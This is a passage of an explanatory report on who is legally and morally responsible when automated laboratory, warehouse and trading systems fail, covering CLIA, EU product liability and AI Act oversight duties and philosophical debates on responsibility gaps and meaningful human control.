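Laboratory law places much more responsibility on one person. Under CLIA, the main US law on medical laboratories, the director is responsible for the laboratory's overall operation, including accurate and prompt reporting. The director can delegate many tasks but remains responsible for ensuring that staff do them properly. One person can direct up to five laboratories that perform more than the simplest tests, and must normally visit each at least once every six months. ISO 15189 also allows the director to delegate duties but not ultimate responsibility.

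At Mayo Clinic's pace of one result per second, a director would be responsible for about 86,000 results a day. Nobody could read them all, so the important decision is whether to approve the rules for releasing them automatically. ISO 15189 requires a laboratory to approve these rules, test them before use and after changes, and make sure the staff who authorise results understand them. The College of American Pathologists has required the director to sign a policy approving autoverification.

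A technologist who releases a held result makes a judgement about one patient, but the person who approves a rule for releasing results automatically makes that judgement months in advance, for every patient who meets the rule's conditions. Approval therefore has to include checking that the conditions still hold. For example, Mayo's haemolysis rule was sensible until a new analyser came with a differently worded warning.

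If US authorities revoke a laboratory's certificate, the people who owned or operated it can't own or operate another for two years. "Operator" can include the laboratory's director.

The treating doctor has a separate duty to the patient. A doctor can normally rely on a laboratory's result but should check whether it fits the patient's condition. A potassium level of 7.5 in someone who feels well and has a normal heart tracing is a good reason to repeat the test before starting treatment. A wrong result of 5.4 is harder to spot, so a court would be less likely to find the doctor careless for believing it.

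### What the makers of laboratory equipment owe

In the United States, the maker of an analyser must run a quality system, investigate complaints and report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), usually within 30 days. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have largely followed the international standard ISO 13485. A maker that plans to retrain a machine-learning component can ask the FDA to approve a plan for the changes in advance. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application each time.

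Software is harder to classify. Under a 2016 law, software that only stores, transfers or displays laboratory results is not a medical device, but software that interprets them can be. Middleware that releases or holds results is close to the boundary between the two. The FDA issued a rule to regulate tests that laboratories develop themselves as medical devices. A federal court in Texas struck it down in March 2025, and the FDA withdrew it later that year, so responsibility for such tests rests mainly with the laboratory and its director.

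The EU divides laboratory devices into four classes, from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. Manufacturers must show that a device performs as they claim, monitor its performance after sale, and report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner for the most severe. For most devices above class A, an independent body must also assess the manufacturer's evidence. Hospitals can make devices for their own patients under lighter rules if no equivalent product on the market meets their needs.

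A laboratory remains responsible after a manufacturer issues a warning. Trinity Biotech issued three safety notices about its diabetes analysers, but someone in each laboratory had to read them, check the machine and decide which patients to test again.

### The employer and the robot's maker

In a warehouse, the first duty falls on the employer. US law requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. EU law requires employers to ensure workers' safety in every aspect of the work. Hiring an outside safety firm doesn't relieve an EU employer of this duty, and neither does workers' own duty to be careful. A company therefore can't defend a badly placed fence just by saying that a technician should have stayed behind it.

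The duty also covers the pace of work, though that is harder to enforce than a requirement to put up a fence. A technician hit by a robot can identify what injured her, but a sore shoulder may come from thousands of movements that were each harmless. In December 2024 Amazon settled several US federal cases about strains and similar injuries by paying $145,000 and agreeing to safety measures across the company.

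A machine's maker must assess the machine's risks, remove them through design where possible and warn about the rest. The EU's new machinery law keeps this approach and adds duties for software, including the supervisory function described earlier. If a machine-learning component performs a safety function and its behaviour can evolve, an independent body must assess it.

A warehouse operator that alters a robot can unintentionally take on the maker's duties for the altered part. This happens if the original maker didn't plan for the change and it creates a new hazard requiring significant new protection. Changing a route map wouldn't normally count, but replacing the software that controls when the robot stops for a person almost certainly would.

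### Compensation for faulty software

In most of the United States, a worker injured by a robot can often collect workers' compensation regardless of who was at fault. In return, the worker usually can't sue the employer. The worker can still sue the robot's maker, which is one reason product liability matters so much in warehouses.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by defective products. EU countries must implement it by 9 December 2026. It covers products first sold or put into service after that date, so warehouse robots already in use by then remain under the 1985 rules. The new directive explicitly covers software, including AI systems and updates, but not free open-source software supplied non-commercially.

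An injured person has to show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. That could help a patient or technician who cannot examine a learned model.

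Suppose a software update shrinks a robot's detection zone and the robot breaks a technician's foot. The maker is liable even though the robot was safe when it left the factory, because the maker controlled the update. The maker owes the technician the same amount even if a remote supervisor saw the danger and failed to press stop, but it might recover some of the money from the employer. If the technician had climbed over the fence, the court could reduce the award.

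The directive covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a pension fund that overpaid for shares couldn't claim. Only individuals can claim, so a warehouse couldn't claim for broken goods either. The fund and the warehouse would have to rely on their contracts or on ordinary negligence law. The European Commission proposed a second directive to help people prove negligence involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

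A patient harmed by a wrong potassium result could claim against the analyser's maker if the analyser was defective. If the analyser worked properly but the laboratory had set a bad release limit, the patient would usually have to bring a negligence claim against the hospital.

### What the EU's AI Act adds

The AI Act imposes its strictest general requirements on uses it classifies as high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed these requirements by 12 to 16 months because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

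| Use | Treatment | Date for the main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| A learned model that decides when or what to trade | Not high-risk | None |
| Software that manages workers in certain ways | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in laboratory devices that need independent assessment | High-risk | 2 August 2028 |
| AI that performs a safety function in machinery | High-risk, through machinery law | 2 August 2028 |

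Automated trading is not on the EU's list of high-risk categories, although it can damage a whole market in minutes. The categories concern health, safety and fundamental rights, and trading firms already have detailed rules of their own. ESMA points out that the EU reviews the list every year, so trading could still be added.

The Act covers AI systems, a category that generally excludes software that only follows rules written by people. It therefore probably doesn't cover the thyroid laboratory's release rules, although errors from those rules could harm patients just as errors from a learned model could.

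Even some laboratory software that uses machine learning isn't high-risk. The EU puts most analysers in class A, where makers assess their own products, so a model that only helps to run the machine may not have to meet the strict requirements for high-risk systems. Software that looks for leukaemia in blood films is in a higher class and needs independent assessment. Team-NB, an association of the bodies that carry out these assessments, confirms that the high-risk requirements will apply directly to such devices.

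That may change before the 2028 date. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* describes a proposal to exempt medical and laboratory devices from the Act's directly applicable requirements, unless the Commission later applies specific ones. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's wider plan for device law. The full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). A favourable vote wouldn't complete the process.

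Machinery has already moved in this way, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. The 2026 changes also clarify that a model that only improves performance isn't a safety component, provided its failure wouldn't endanger anyone. A warehouse can therefore treat a learned route planner as an efficiency tool if each robot has a separate scanner and brake circuit, but not if the planner is the only thing keeping robots away from people.

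High-risk worker-management systems include those that evaluate workers' performance or assign tasks based on individual behaviour. Software that sends the next pod to whichever station is free probably isn't high-risk, but it probably is if it sends one worker more pods because it has learned that she is faster.

A grace period will exempt many older systems from the new requirements. If a maker has legally sold one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting those requirements. A laboratory could therefore buy an exempt blood-film reader in 2030 if the design dated from 2027. A significant design change ends the exemption, and makers and regulators will probably disagree about how much retraining counts as a significant change.

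### What Article 14 asks of the monitor

Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the person on duty must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
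- stop the system safely

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Before using a high-risk system at work, employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives.

For software that reads blood films, the maker might show the technologist each cell beside the proposed type and state which rare cells the model often misses. The laboratory would then have to give her enough time to check the cells. If these rules are broken, the maker or the organisation, not the technologist, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of a large company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

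Article 14 sets no minimum time for a decision or minimum share of faults that people must catch. Even if a maker provided a clear screen and a stop button, a laboratory could still give one person 12 held results a minute to review. The duty to support staff ought to rule this out, but a regulator would have to decide how much support is enough.

### When nobody could predict the machine

Legal duties determine who answers to a regulator and who pays, but not who deserves blame. Suppose a firm retrains a trading program over the weekend and doesn't tell the risk analyst who monitors it. On Monday the program buys far too many shares. An alert appears within five seconds, but the analyst's screen shows only the total position, which often rises after the market opens. She needs 90 seconds to find the program and pause it, and by then the firm has lost €2 million.

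We normally hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they know enough about it and can control it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that the makers and operators of learning machines can't fully meet these conditions, because they can't fully predict what the machines will do after learning from new data. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

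His argument clears the analyst, because she couldn't have predicted the purchases and had no real control until most of the damage was done. It may seem to clear everyone else too, since nobody at the firm chose those trades.

The usual reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk without predicting exactly how it will turn out. An owner who lets a dog run loose in a playground can be at fault without knowing whom it will bite. Someone at the trading firm decided to put a retrained model into live trading without a tight position limit and without telling the monitor. That person could easily have foreseen that the model might behave differently.

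Some philosophers therefore deny that there is a gap. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that our ordinary ways of holding people to account are flexible enough for new technology. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci thought, also in 2021, that the gap was several problems, including who deserves blame, who has to explain a decision and who has a duty to prevent harm. On that view, the firm in the example might easily find someone who should have prevented the loss but struggle to explain why the model bought the shares.

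Matthias's argument is strongest for kinds of harm that nobody had reason to expect. The simulated traders that learned to place small orders might once have been an example. Researchers have now published that result, so a firm whose software did the same would find it much harder to claim surprise. The argument also barely applies to Knight, whose router did not learn. Blame was hard to assign there because the failure built up from separate mistakes over nine years.

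### When the nearest person takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried more that the wrong person would be blamed than that no one would be. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argued that a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She drew on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both, public accounts stressed the operators' errors, although the automation had given them confusing information.

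A later case fits the description of a crumple zone well. In 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Her job was to watch a car that usually drove itself, which people do badly. The fit is not perfect, because Vasquez had also done something wrong. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone.

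Citigroup told reporters that the losses "arose from an individual error that was identified and corrected within minutes". That is accurate, but it doesn't mention the missing basket limit or the alerts that nobody escalated. The regulators didn't follow that account, and they fined the companies. Regulators can therefore keep one person from taking the blame for a wider failure if their rules put the duty on the firm and they investigate the controls as well as the mistake.

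The trader bore some blame because there was time to read the total on the last pop-up before confirming it. The staff on the covering desk had a much better excuse, since they had only just taken over and usually watched a different kind of order. The risk analyst in the example has an even better one. A fair test is what a competent person could have done with the same screen in the same number of seconds. If they could have done very little, disciplining the analyst would be unjust and would also leave the weekend's decision unexamined.

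If only the company is fined, shareholders bear the cost, while managers who knew about problems and didn't fix them may lose nothing. The UK's rules on senior managers are meant to shift some of the blame from staff who had seconds to act to managers who had months.

### Rules that ask too much of people

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and found that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies expect of them. He also found that the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt algorithms they shouldn't be using at all.

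Green proposed reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the task and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan.

He wrote about government decisions such as bail and welfare, where a person's rights are at stake and nobody can easily check whether a prediction was right. A trading firm or laboratory often finds out within hours or days. His first point still applies, because laboratory staff supervising a model caught fewer swapped samples than the model caught alone. In the analyst's case, the firm could truthfully tell its regulator that a qualified person was monitoring the program in real time, but that monitoring would have done very little to prevent the loss.

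Removing the person isn't a good answer either. The trader found Citigroup's error after two monitoring teams had missed it, and a technologist found Mayo's faulty rule. Human oversight in these fields works alongside hard blocks, protective stops and control samples, which don't depend on anyone's attention. Green's proposal would be fairly easy to adopt here, since a firm can plant test faults and count how many its staff catch. If a firm found that its analyst needed 90 seconds to stop a program, it would have to set trading limits so that it could afford 90 seconds of losses.

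### Control without a hand on the button

The phrase "meaningful human control" came from debates about autonomous weapons, where many people agreed that humans should keep such control but few could define it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for people to be in control of an automated system.

The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. A warehouse robot that stops for a person meets this condition in that respect, even if nobody is watching. Knight's router did not meet it, because it kept buying shares for customers who already had all they wanted.

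The other condition, tracing, is that what the system does can be traced to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for it. Signing a form doesn't meet this condition by itself. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate, but he didn't know the router could send orders without limit, and it seems nobody else at Knight did by 2012.

On this account, the analyst never had meaningful control, and adding a second analyst wouldn't have created it. A position limit that blocked further orders would have made the program respond to the firm's reasons within a second. Tracing would require someone at the firm who approved the retrained model, understood how it might go wrong and made sure the monitor knew about the change. If there was such a person and they took a careless risk, they are to blame. If the firm never appointed one, the fault lies with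 the managers who let the model trade anyway.

Critics find the conditions hard to measure. A trader may want an order filled while a risk manager at the same company wants it stopped, and it isn't obvious whose reasons the software should track. It is also unclear how much a person has to understand. A laboratory director can explain a rule that holds potassium results from haemolysed samples, but might know only how a model with a thousand inputs performed in testing.

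A stricter tracing requirement could also shift blame from operators to managers who have little power to prevent the failure. A director in charge of five laboratories might sign off on a model that the supplier refuses to explain, then take the blame when it fails. To avoid this, the director would need the right to see the supplier's test data, enough staff to check them, and the authority to refuse the model.
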